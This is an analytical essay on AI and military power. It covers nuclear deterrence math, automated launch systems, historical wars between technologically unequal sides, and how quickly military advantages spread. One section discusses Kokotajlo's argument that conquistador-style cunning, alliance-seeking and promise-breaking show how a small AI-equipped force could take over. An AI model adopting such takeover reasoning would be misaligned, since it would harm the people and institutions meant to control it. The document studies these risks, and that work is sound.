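Pimpale's main argument is that AI could make missile defence cheaper than attack. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so an attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, a state could put tens of thousands of them in orbit.

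Pimpale's evidence doesn't support a tenfold fall in costs. He cites the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, which spend 28–48% of their money on research and development and 21–22% on administration and sales. Even if AI eliminated both expenses, the companies' total costs would still be between a third and a half of their present level. Pimpale expects some production costs to fall too, because components are often far more expensive than their materials. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But to make the whole product ten times cheaper, AI would also have to cut production costs by about 70–80%.

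Orbiting interceptors also circle the Earth about every 90 minutes, so most of them are over the wrong part of the world when a missile takes off. The attacker can add cheap decoys, use hypersonic missiles that change course, or attack the defence system itself. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop every bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon suggests that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's country, as traffickers do with drugs.

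### How close to perfect a strike must be

Suppose the weaker side has 100 launchers and the attacker has the same chance, *p*, of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is *p*¹⁰⁰.

| Success rate per launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

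Missile defence can make up for a less accurate strike. If each launcher carries one single-warhead missile and the strike has a 95% chance of destroying each launcher, a defence system that stops 90% of the surviving missiles raises the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation from 0.6% to 61%. There is still a 39% chance that at least one warhead gets through.

In reality, the launchers' fates would not be independent. Suppose the attacker uses one AI system to find them all, and the system has a 95% chance of working perfectly and a 5% chance of failing completely. Five launchers still survive on average, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.6% to 95%, and there is a 5% chance that all 100 survive. The defender can create the same problem by fitting every launcher with the same flawed radio.

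Shared failures can also make a strike less likely to succeed than the attacker thinks. An attacker with a 99.9% success rate in tests would expect a 90% chance of destroying every launcher. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that the defender has secretly learned to fool the attacker's sensors and save several launchers, the real chance of destroying them all is about 81%.

Testing can't show whether a strike would work reliably enough. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, the attacker would need about 3,000 realistic trials in a row without a failure, but it can't rehearse even one real attack on the enemy's forces. Fearon considers this very important because a strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps. He doubts that even a superintelligent AI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

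### Whether deterrence will hold

Hendrycks and colleagues take the threat more seriously. They think AI might open some of these routes and might also produce weapons nobody can yet foresee. Fearon objects that if we assume AI can do anything the laws of physics permit, the threats are endless and we can't prepare for them. This is a fair point about planning, but it doesn't rule out such weapons.

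Both sides of the debate cite AI deception. Hendrycks and colleagues think it could hide a state's intentions or capabilities and undermine its rivals' awareness. Edward Geist thinks it could preserve deterrence by denying an attacker a clear picture, according to the summary of his work in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025). Deception probably helps the defender more here, because the attacker has to find every weapon and the defender needs to hide only a few.

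Some reasons to doubt nuclear deterrence don't depend on future AI. In 2006, the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press warned that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending. They made similar claims 17 years later, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. Pimpale cites their 2017 work on *counterforce*, attacks on an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. They found that missiles had become much more accurate, so an attacker could use smaller warheads that produce little fallout. Pimpale estimates that a counterforce strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make leaders less reluctant to order one. Accuracy helps most against silos, which don't move, and does little against submarines the attacker hasn't located.

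The two sides also disagree about how much damage a state would accept. Most academics think that even 10% of Russia's or China's weapons would be devastating, so destroying the other 90% in a strike would make little difference. US policy has long put more weight on limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A government that takes this view might consider an imperfect strike if it thought nuclear war was coming anyway.

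The other major uncertainty is how fast AI will improve. A rival would see new satellites, ocean sensors or missile defences being deployed and would have years to respond. But it might not notice if an AI system suddenly got much better at analysing images its owner already had. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast AI progress could open such "windows of vulnerability", but doubt that a leader would attack during one, because that would mean trusting an AI system enough to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. When the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it didn't attack the Soviet Union.

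Fearon and the others who expect deterrence to hold have the better case at present for large arsenals with submarines at sea. Small arsenals are much less secure. If a state has 20 launchers instead of 100, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each one has an 82% chance of destroying them all. North Korea, Fearon's main example, may therefore lose its protection long before Russia does.

### What a frightened state might do

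A state that fears losing its deterrent may build more weapons. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, going from 100 launchers to 300 cuts its chance of destroying them all from 37% to 5%. But the attacker can expand its forces too, and Pimpale warns that a state behind in AI might pay more for each new silo than its rival pays to counter it. Winter-Levy expects an arms race to increase hostility and accidents, for example if missile trucks have to drive faster.

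Another response is *launch on warning*, which means firing when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead lands. There may be very little time to check the warning, because a submarine-launched missile on a low path could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. In 1983, a Soviet warning system gave a false alarm of incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction and reported it as one. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, warns that a future officer might trust an AI system too much to make the same judgement. Developers would also have to train the system largely on simulated attacks, because there are few real ones.

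A state can also delegate the launch decision, so that killing its leaders doesn't prevent retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for this purpose. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. Horowitz writes that, in most accounts, it tried to contact the General Staff after detecting a nuclear attack. If it got no reply, it passed launch authority to local commanders and sent up rockets to transmit the order. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

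Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued in War on the Rocks, a defence website, that the United States needs a dead hand too. Another article there points out that an aggressor could also use one. Russia might invade Estonia and announce that a computer would launch nuclear weapons if NATO intervened. This threat could be more credible than one from a leader who might back down. But Lonergan notes that deterrence also requires an enemy to believe that it won't suffer if it complies, and that a system nobody can stop makes this harder to believe.

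Horowitz concludes that states are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways the more confident they are that they can retaliate. A stronger side that gets better at finding its rival's weapons may therefore put itself in more danger. He also thinks the risks of AI may make governments more careful with it.

The United States, Britain, France and China have all said they won't give AI control over key nuclear decisions. But the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that there are no agreed definitions or accountability mechanisms for keeping a "human in the loop". A state could claim to meet that standard if a local commander had orders to fire on losing contact with the capital, even if a computer determined when contact had been lost.

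## Past wars between sides with unequal technology

Past wars are a rough guide to how an AI army might fare against a side with neither AI nor nuclear weapons. Before 1945, a weaker side couldn't save itself by threatening to destroy its enemy's cities within the hour, so its fate depended on the fighting and on what the victor was willing to do afterwards. The side with better weapons won in the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, the First Opium War, the Anglo-Zulu War, the Battle of Omdurman in Sudan and the Gulf War of 1991, but its weapons explain some of these victories much better than others.

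### Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 Spaniards, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. Cortés took its emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan, but in 1520 the city's inhabitants rebelled and drove the Spaniards out, killing hundreds of them. He returned the next year and took the city after a siege of about three months. Estimates of the defenders' dead start at around 100,000 and are very uncertain. Spain then ruled Mexico for three centuries.

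Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards both when he lost the city and when he took it, and their swords, armour and guns were much the same. But by the time he took it, he had built 13 boats to control the surrounding lake, and smallpox had killed many of the defenders, including a new emperor. According to AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a 2020 post by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, he also had between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors on his side by then, so Spaniards made up about 1% of his army.

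In Peru, Francisco Pizarro had 168 Spaniards when he met the Inca emperor Atahualpa in November 1532. The Incas had just been through an epidemic and a civil war, which Atahualpa had won. Pizarro said he came in peace, then ambushed the emperor and his mostly unarmed attendants. The Spaniards killed perhaps 2,000 or more people without losing a man. They captured Atahualpa and later killed him, and in 1533 they took the Inca capital, Cuzco, with the help of local forces.

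Guns and horses helped make the ambush one-sided, but Atahualpa's decision to meet armed strangers without an armed guard gave Pizarro his opportunity. The Incas did better once they knew their enemy. In a revolt that began in 1536, they wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, though they failed to retake Cuzco. The last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

### The conquistadors as a precedent for AI

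Kokotajlo used these conquests to answer people who think an AI system could take over the world only if it had more power than the rest of the world combined. He argued that a small force can sometimes conquer a huge territory if its technology and cunning are better than its enemy's, "but not that much better". It can do so even if it knows little about the place and its members fight each other. For example, Cortés had to defeat a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him.

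Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the early 1500s, usually with about a thousand soldiers. Some of his opponents had more cannons. Kokotajlo attributes his success to Portugal's somewhat better ships, armour and guns, long experience of taking ports, and a talent for finding local allies.

Kokotajlo tries to separate the effects of technology and cunning by imagining that Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left. He doubts that they would have taken over Mexico. This suggests that an AI-equipped side might not need extraordinary weapons. It might win with better software for drones and missile defence, plus good advice on which allies to seek and when to break promises.

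Readers objected that Kokotajlo had underrated disease. Old World diseases may eventually have killed 90% or more of the native population of the Americas. People in Africa had more immunity, and European powers couldn't conquer most of the continent until the late 19th century. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests happen in times of chaos, but he removed it after reading three history books. He also notes that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. The 90% figure covers deaths over most of a century of epidemics. The first epidemic killed a smaller share, but it came at an especially bad time for the Aztecs.

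Many historians reject the question of how a small group of Spaniards defeated such large empires. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024), a review of eight recent books, calls the question misleading. In one of those books, Stefan Rinke treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among the peoples of the region. The Totonacs and Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards to advance their own political goals. In another, Matthew Restall regrets having used the phrase "native allies" in an earlier edition, because local leaders often proposed the alliances themselves.

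J. C. Sharman, a Cambridge professor of international relations, goes further in *Myths of military revolution* (2018). He argues that European expeditions overseas lacked the drilled armies and new tactics that supposedly gave Europeans their edge. Before the Industrial Revolution, he thinks, Europeans expanded by winning local support and especially by deferring to powerful states in Asia and Africa. According to London Review Bookshop's summary of his book *Empires of the Weak*, Europeans dominated the sea largely by default, because the great land powers had little interest in it. This point weakens the case of Albuquerque in particular.

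Kokotajlo and the historians agree that allies were essential to the Spaniards, but disagree about who was using whom. The Tlaxcalans weren't dupes, since in 1521 they got what they wanted, the end of Aztec power. But the Spaniards later broke their treaties and ruled everyone, which supports Kokotajlo. They may have managed this less through cunning than because Spain could keep sending ships and men, Tlaxcala had no way to threaten Spain, and epidemics kept killing Spain's rivals in Mexico.

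Kokotajlo also denies that he picked unusual cases, arguing that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and the Spaniards conquered both. Smaller societies often resisted better. Hennessy, a historian of the Caribbean, notes that the two centralised empires fell quickly, while nomadic and jungle peoples stayed unconquered for centuries. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico. They had Spanish weapons, but they found no emperor to capture and no large army to join. An AI-equipped side that planned to win by seizing an enemy's leaders might have the same problem in a country without centralised leadership.

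### Industrial weapons in China and Africa

Sharman's argument covers only the period before the Industrial Revolution, and the gap in weapons was much wider afterward. In the First Opium War (1839–42), Britain fought China over trade, including British merchants' sales of opium. The British force grew from about 4,000 soldiers in 1840 to about 12,000 in 1842, plus several thousand sailors. China nominally had hundreds of thousands of soldiers. About 70 people on the British side and several thousand on the Chinese side died in battle. China ceded Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and paid 21 million silver dollars.

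The most important weapon was the armed steamship. The *Nemesis*, an iron steamer with a shallow hull, could go up rivers and tow sailing warships against the wind. In July 1842 the British used this mobility to take the city of Zhenjiang and block the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing. On land, many Chinese soldiers had outdated matchlock guns, and others had only bows or spears.

Chinese mistakes widened the gap. Many coastal forts had fixed guns pointing out to sea and little protection at the back, so the British landed troops and walked round them. Commanders sent the emperor false reports of victories, which delayed a proper response. Britain had few local allies, but more than half its soldiers came from India. This time disease hurt the stronger side, killing more than 400 men in the British garrison on the island of Chusan in the second half of 1840, several times as many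 as the British lost in battle in the whole war. Britain also limited its aims to money, ports and an island, and never tried to govern China.

In January 1879, Britain invaded the Zulu kingdom in southern Africa with about 17,000 troops, around half of them Africans. The Zulus had perhaps 40,000 warriors, who relied mainly on spears, though thousands also had old guns. On 22 January, about 20,000 of them attacked a camp of some 1,800 at Isandlwana and killed more than 1,300, losing at least 1,000 of their own. The defenders had breech-loading rifles and two field guns, but their commander, Lord Chelmsford, had left the camp unfortified and taken half his force away to look for the Zulu army.

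That night, about 150 soldiers with the same rifles fought off 3,000 to 4,000 Zulus at nearby Rorke's Drift from behind walls of grain bags and biscuit boxes, losing 17 men. Chelmsford learned from this, and in July he attacked the Zulu capital, Ulundi, with over 5,000 men in a tight square with artillery and hand-cranked Gatling guns. He lost about a dozen men, and the Zulus lost more than 1,000. Britain deposed their king, split the kingdom among 13 chiefs, and annexed it in 1887 after years of civil war. The British had better weapons throughout the Zulu war, but their results depended on how they deployed.

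The Battle of Omdurman was even more one-sided. On 2 September 1898, about 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops under Herbert Kitchener met some 52,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state, which had ruled most of Sudan since 1885. Kitchener's force killed about 11,000 Mahdist soldiers with artillery, rifles, gunboats and Maxim machine guns, while fewer than 50 of its own were killed. Britain and Egypt then ruled Sudan jointly until 1956, with Britain in charge.

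Kitchener had spent over two years preparing for that morning. His engineers built a railway across the desert to carry his supplies and gunboats around the unnavigable parts of the Nile. About two-thirds of his soldiers were Egyptian or Sudanese. The Mahdist leader, the Khalifa, helped him by abandoning a gorge where the Mahdists could have blocked the river, and by attacking over open ground in daylight. A night attack would have made Kitchener's guns much less effective.

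An army with such weapons but without Kitchener's preparation had lost an earlier battle in Sudan. In 1883, William Hicks, a retired British officer, led about 10,000 Egyptian troops armed with modern rifles, artillery and machine guns against the Mahdists. Many of his men were unwilling conscripts, and they ran short of water. The Mahdists killed all but a few hundred of them and kept their weapons.

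### Why the Gulf War was so one-sided

In early 1991, a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in under six weeks. According to *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996), the coalition had 795,000 troops and lost 240 of them to the enemy, fewer than one in 3,000. That loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the 1967 war, which is famous for Israel's easy victory. Estimates of Iraqi military deaths range from several thousand to tens of thousands.

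Stephen Biddle, an American defence analyst, thought the many people who credited the coalition's technology, especially its air power, were at most half right. Bombing destroyed about 48% of Iraq's tanks in the area, but around 2,000 survived, and many of their crews fought. In the Battle of 73 Easting, American cavalry destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one of its own to enemy fire. Iraqi soldiers kept shooting even as American tanks drove past them.

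Better tanks don't explain the result either. US Marines fought in 1960s tanks that lacked the army's best armour, guns and sights, yet lost fewer tanks than the army did. At the army's training centre in California, units with the newest tanks almost always lost mock battles to a full-time resident team that simulated older Soviet tanks and knew the ground well. Skill alone doesn't explain the result, since earlier armies with a large advantage in skill had suffered far heavier losses.

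Biddle concluded that technology and skill had multiplied each other's effects. Iraq's best units had piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand couldn't stop a tank shell, and in a flat desert it showed the Americans where to aim. Iraqi lookouts also failed to warn the main force, so many crews mistook the first explosions for an air raid and left their tanks for shelters. American crews could exploit these mistakes from a mile away because they had thermal sights, which detect heat and let them see through that day's sandstorm.

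He tested this with a detailed computer simulation of 73 Easting, which could refight the battle with different weapons or different mistakes:

| Change to the simulated battle | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis get a warning | about 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly | 5 |
| Iraqis get a warning and dig in properly | almost 50 |
| Americans have no thermal sights | 16 |
| Americans have no thermal sights, and Iraqis get a warning | 39 |
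| Americans have neither thermal sights nor control of the air | 40 |
| Americans attack in a strung-out formation | more than 25 |

When the simulated Iraqis corrected both mistakes, their losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30. They went from losing 43 vehicles for every American one to losing fewer than one, though neither side's weapons had changed. An advantage like the ninefold one in RAND's example therefore depends on which two armies are fighting, and it can disappear if the weaker one learns to dig in.

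The simulation covers one afternoon in a flat desert and tested only two of Iraq's many mistakes. Digging a tank in hides it from other tanks but not from a drone overhead, so hiding is harder now. But other wars support the general finding. In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle argued that since the First World War, success on land has depended mainly on *force employment*, or how an army uses its troops and weapons. Good armies spread out, use cover, combine infantry with artillery and tanks, and keep reserves behind the front. One of his cases was Operation Goodwood in July 1944, when British forces with more than 1,000 tanks and large fleets of bombers failed to break through a deep German defence.

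Biddle thought new technology would widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but do little to change wars between equally skilled ones. A side without the technology can therefore protect itself to some extent by training well, but it has very little room for error. In the simulation, correcting just one of the two mistakes hardly helped the Iraqis.

The political result was more limited than the military one. The coalition achieved its stated aim of restoring Kuwait's independence, and War Room, a US Army War College podcast, credits the speed of the victory to the decision to stop there. Saddam Hussein stayed in power, and American aircraft patrolled Iraq's skies for more than a decade, until the United States invaded in 2003.

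### How often weaker sides win

Estimating how often the stronger side wins requires results from many wars. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) counted the results of about 200 unequal wars since 1800. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's figure, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere, and included a war only if the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. A state with five times its enemy's population and twice as many soldiers would just qualify.

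The weaker side won nearly 30% of these wars, and its share rose over time. A summary of his 2005 book, French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »* (2013), gives these figures:

| Period | Number of wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

The last period had only 43 wars, so the true rate could easily be 15 points higher or lower, but the rise is too large to be chance. The cause is less clear, partly because many of the later wars were fought against colonial rule and the Soviet Union, China or the United States often armed the weaker side. Arreguín-Toft also discusses the spread of modern small arms and of nationalism as possible explanations.

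He considers strategy the best predictor of who wins. In a *direct* approach, a side tries to destroy the enemy's forces or hold ground against them. In an *indirect* approach, it attacks the enemy's will to fight. The weaker side does this through guerrilla warfare, and the stronger side through what he calls barbarism, the systematic abuse of civilians and prisoners. The stronger side won 76% of the time when both took the same kind of approach, but the weaker side won 63% of the time when their approaches differed. The Zulus and the Mahdists met the British army head-on and lost. Guerrillas who avoid battle can outlast an army that seeks it, as long as they have somewhere to hide and people to support them.

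These percentages don't prove that choosing guerrilla warfare raises a side's chances by that much. Sides with mountains, popular support or a friendly neighbour are more likely to choose it, and those advantages would help them whatever strategy they chose. Guerrillas also tend to lose to an enemy that uses barbarism against civilians. That is a bad sign for people facing an AI army, because machines would carry out orders to harm civilians unless someone had built them to refuse.

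The study also measures size rather than technology. Its formula would give an army of ten million drones and no soldiers a military power of zero. The study is good evidence that a large advantage in people and troops often fails to win a war, but only indirect evidence about an advantage in AI.

### Winning battles without keeping control

During the Vietnam War, the United States tried something close to an automated battlefield. From 1968, in an operation called Igloo White, aircraft dropped thousands of sensors along the supply routes through Laos. The sensors picked up the sound and vibration of trucks, computers in Thailand worked out where the trucks were heading, and controllers sent aircraft to bomb them. The air force reported destroying so many trucks that the CIA heavily discounted its figures. North Vietnam still moved enough supplies to invade the South with tanks in 1972.

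American forces won most of the large battles in the Vietnam War. About 58,000 Americans died, compared with perhaps a million Communist soldiers. American planners assumed that North Vietnam would give up after enough losses. According to Arreguín-Toft, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had concluded by 1967 that inflicting that many losses would mean virtual genocide. The last American combat troops left in 1973, and North Vietnam took Saigon two years later.

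In 1975, the political scientist Andrew Mack argued that stronger powers lose such wars because they have less at stake. In his account, the American public tired of the Vietnam War first because North Vietnam was fighting for its survival and the United States was not. Arreguín-Toft objects that great powers often care intensely about distant wars once they have joined them, and that Mack's theory doesn't explain why some of these wars end quickly. But he accepts that a long war makes the stronger side politically vulnerable, and his own theory predicts when a war is likely to be long.

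It is also easy to call a war won too soon. The publisher's description of Arreguín-Toft (2005) says the United States won its war in Afghanistan in a few months in 2002. A database that recorded that result would have needed correcting in 2021, when the Taliban retook power.

Governments make this mistake before wars too. In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, Michael O'Hanlon warns that wars often begin when an aggressor thinks it can win quickly, frequently with a new technology. In 1914, Germany counted on its railways and a detailed timetable to defeat France in weeks. In 1941, Hitler sent an army deep into the Soviet Union without winter coats. The US government expected precision weapons to make the 2003 invasion of Iraq easy, and Vladimir Putin seems to have expected his 2022 invasion of Ukraine to go almost as smoothly as his seizure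 of Crimea. O'Hanlon worries that AI could similarly tempt a leader by seeming to offer a fast way to kill or cut off the enemy's leadership.

His examples are all failures, and all from 1914 or later, so they can't show how often such plans fail. Before 1900, the side that started a war won more than 70% of the time, according to the political scientists Lindley and Schildkraut, so leaders who expected to win were usually right. Success can also cause later mistakes. CSET says the Gulf War convinced some American officials that technology would remove much of the confusion of war, an idea that fared badly in Iraq and Afghanistan over the following decades.

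### How far the comparison with AI holds

Famous wars are a biased sample. People remember Omdurman because its result was so extreme, and few outside Sudan remember Hicks's defeat. In January 1842, a few months before Britain dictated terms to China, about 4,500 British and Indian soldiers left Kabul with some 12,000 servants and family members. Afghan fighters, cold and hunger killed or scattered nearly all of them within a week. In 1896, Ethiopia destroyed an Italian army at Adwa after its emperor bought tens of thousands of modern rifles, many from Europeans. Kabul and Adwa suggest very different lessons about European weapons than Omdurman and Ulundi do.

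Some patterns appear in both the victories and the defeats, so they are more likely to apply to AI. An army facing an unfamiliar weapon makes its worst mistakes early, as Atahualpa did. The stronger side needs supplies and usually local help. Limited aims are easier to achieve than lasting control of a hostile population. Both sides also adapt. The Incas, for example, forced captured Spaniards to make gunpowder, and later weapons have spread in similar ways.

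AI differs most from earlier weapons in how skill spreads. A good tank crew takes months or years to train, and its experience is lost when the crew dies. Once a program can drive a tank well, its owner can copy it into 10,000 tanks in a day. If Biddle is right that technology is most powerful in skilled hands, an AI army might gain both the technology and the skill at once, which Hicks's conscripts could not. Copying skill could also help the weaker side. If a cheap program had helped Iraqi crews dig deeper and post better lookouts, they might have corrected their two mistakes in Biddle's simulation.

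A stolen or copied AI model also spreads faster than a rifle. The Zulus captured breech-loading rifles at Isandlwana but couldn't make more, and had little ammunition for them. A militia that obtained a good targeting model could run a copy on every suitable computer it had, though it would still need drones.

The other major difference is that an AI army may need far fewer soldiers. Cortés had so few men that he had to find allies, Kitchener relied on Egyptian and Sudanese troops, and the British in China relied on Indian troops. These allies and troops had their own interests, and the conquerors had to bargain with them or pay them. A conqueror with enough machines could do without them. Losing machines instead of soldiers might also remove much of the public pressure that, in Mack's account, ended the American war in Vietnam.

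No side with an AI army has yet fought a side without one. In the 2026 war on Iran, AI models helped American staff, but people still flew the aircraft and chose the aims. The history of unequal wars also has no example of machines controlling a defeated population by themselves.

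## How long military leads last and how rivals have responded

A state that gains an AI army might have months or decades to use it before its rivals get one. Past military leads have varied that much. Germany needed about three years to match a new kind of British battleship, while the United States had the only stealth aircraft in service for more than thirty.

### Why some weapons spread faster than others

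Michael Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, attributes such differences to money and organisation. An innovation spreads slowly if it is expensive, or if adopting it requires armed forces to change what they see as their main job or whom they promote. High costs favour rich states, while the need to reorganise can let a newcomer overtake the leader.

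The aircraft carrier required both. Britain invented it in 1918, but its admirals had built their careers on battleships and wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for those ships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and learned to use carriers as mobile airfields. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

Military technology spreads faster when civilians also want it. Railways let 19th-century armies move quickly, but merchants wanted them too, so dense networks spread and no army could hold a lasting lead. Stealth technology has no civilian market and has proved unusually hard to copy.

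Horowitz thinks military AI could spread quickly or slowly. Software that searches drone footage does much the same task as software that labels holiday photos. Training it may take enormous computing power, but running it takes far less, so other armies can use it once they have a copy. A program that coordinates a whole battle must withstand jamming and deception and has no obvious civilian equivalent, so a rival would have to steal or reinvent it. A side without an AI army might therefore get good target recognition quickly but wait much longer for software that can command thousands of machines.

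### The comparison with electricity

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) doubt that commercial technology spreads so easily to weaker armies. They treat AI as a *general-purpose technology*, one that keeps improving, has many uses and works best when other technologies change to suit it. Their main example is electricity. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with one electric motor. American productivity rose in the 1920s, some 40 years after the first practical dynamos, once owners had rebuilt their factories to give each machine its own motor.

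Militaries were just as slow to adopt electrical technology. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and British warships carried radio by 1900, but the German air force didn't have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. Forecasts were also poor. Magazines predicted electric death rays, but the gains came from communications, fire control for guns and factory output. In 1904, the American naval inventor Bradley Fiske wrote that radio had no military use, and that same year Russian forces jammed Japanese radio in the first use of electronic warfare.

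Russia couldn't build on this success. It had few electrical engineers and imported critical parts, which stopped arriving when the First World War began. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans learned its marching orders from its radio messages. The Germans captured about 100,000 Russians. Britain, with a much stronger electrical industry, broke German codes and tracked German submarines.

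To check whether Russia was behind in everything, Ding and Dafoe looked at its submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills. The best ones were about as good as foreign models, but they also depended on German engines, which somewhat weakens the comparison. The study covers only one general-purpose technology.

If AI followed electricity's timetable, it would have its full military effect around the 2050s. Scattered early uses of AI don't refute this, because electricity also had early uses, such as the searchlights the French used against the Prussians in 1870. A stronger objection is that AI, unlike electricity, may speed up its own adoption, because it can write software and teach people to use it.

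### HMS *Dreadnought*

In December 1906, Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with ten 12-inch guns instead of the usual four, and turbines that made it faster than any earlier battleship. It made every older battleship look obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany commissioned its first equivalent in October 1909. Britain stayed ahead by building more, and in 1914 it had roughly three dreadnoughts for every two German ones.

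Admiral John Fisher, the ship's main champion, suggested destroying the German fleet in harbour before it grew too strong. King Edward VII reportedly told him he must be mad.

States could buy dreadnoughts without being able to build them. Brazil had two from British shipyards by 1910, before France or Russia had finished any. That November, the crews mutinied over flogging and turned the guns on Rio de Janeiro, and the government later removed parts of the guns to prevent a repeat. Brazil had bought the ships but did not have a navy that could use them. Even in Britain, the electrical equipment that let one officer fire all of a ship's big guns together spread gradually. According to Ding and Dafoe, about half the battle fleet had it by 1914.

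### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. For the four years in between, no rival of the United States had the weapon. This is probably the closest any state has come to a decisive strategic advantage, yet the United States neither attacked the Soviet Union nor gained control over it.

One reason was that the United States had few bombs. It had about nine in 1946 and 13 in 1947, and a large team needed about two days to assemble each one. The stockpile reached roughly 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, but even that wasn't clearly enough. In May 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities could kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army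 from overrunning Western Europe.

American leaders also thought they had more time. In September 1949, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union had already tested one, but the CIA's analysts had not yet heard about it. Few officials wanted another war, and US policy in 1948 was to reduce Soviet power by means short of war. The armed forces had also shrunk from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, far too few to occupy the Soviet Union.

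The nuclear monopoly gave the United States limited leverage without a believable threat to use the bomb. Stalin blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949, while only the Americans had the bomb. They sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though these couldn't carry atomic weapons. They also supplied the city with an airlift. Stalin publicly belittled the bomb while his scientists raced to build one. Spies had given them a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy.

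A state with an AI army might have fewer of these problems. Automated factories could give it far more than 13 weapons, and robots could do some of the work of an occupation. But it would still have to guess when its lead would end and decide whether to start a war its people might not want.

### Precision strike after 1991

Guided weapons made up about 8% of the bombs and missiles that coalition aircraft used in the 1991 Gulf War. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the share was about two-thirds. For about two decades, only the United States and its allies could use guided weapons on a large scale. This lead lasted much longer than Britain's lead in dreadnoughts because an attacker needed not only guided bombs but also satellites, reconnaissance aircraft and staff who could quickly turn information into targets.

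Rivals found ways to cope before they caught up. Serbian forces in Kosovo hid their tanks and built decoys in 1999. After studying the Gulf War, China's leaders rewrote their military strategy in 1993 and invested heavily in missiles that could hit the air bases and aircraft carriers the United States would need in a war near China.

Russia fired long-range cruise missiles at targets in Syria in 2015. In September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit two Saudi oil sites and briefly cut the country's oil production by about half. The United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which has no network of satellites and aircraft comparable to the American one. By then, cheap satellite navigation and commercial electronics had made accurate weapons available to much poorer states, much as Horowitz would predict.

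### Attacks on a rival's programme

In theory, a side that expects to fall behind may do best to attack while it can. Most states in this position have instead copied the weapon, hidden from it or found an ally. The best evidence comes from nuclear programmes, because a rival's first bomb would cause a sudden and lasting shift in power.

About 30 states have pursued or seriously explored nuclear weapons. Apart from raids during wars already under way, air strikes have hit the programmes of only three: Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025. States have considered attacks more often. The United States discussed striking China's programme in 1963 and 1964 and asked the Soviet Union about joint action, but the Soviets showed no interest. A month before China's first test, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. In 1969, Soviet diplomats sounded out the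 Americans about a Soviet strike on China. In 1994, the Pentagon prepared plans to bomb a North Korean reactor, but a deal ended the crisis.

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied attacks, and serious plans for attacks, on nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000. They found that states were more likely to attack or seriously plan to when the two sides had fought before, when their foreign policies differed sharply, and when the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. A growing threat was therefore not enough by itself to prompt an attack. In a second study, they concluded that attacks had delayed some programmes, but only under fairly narrow conditions.

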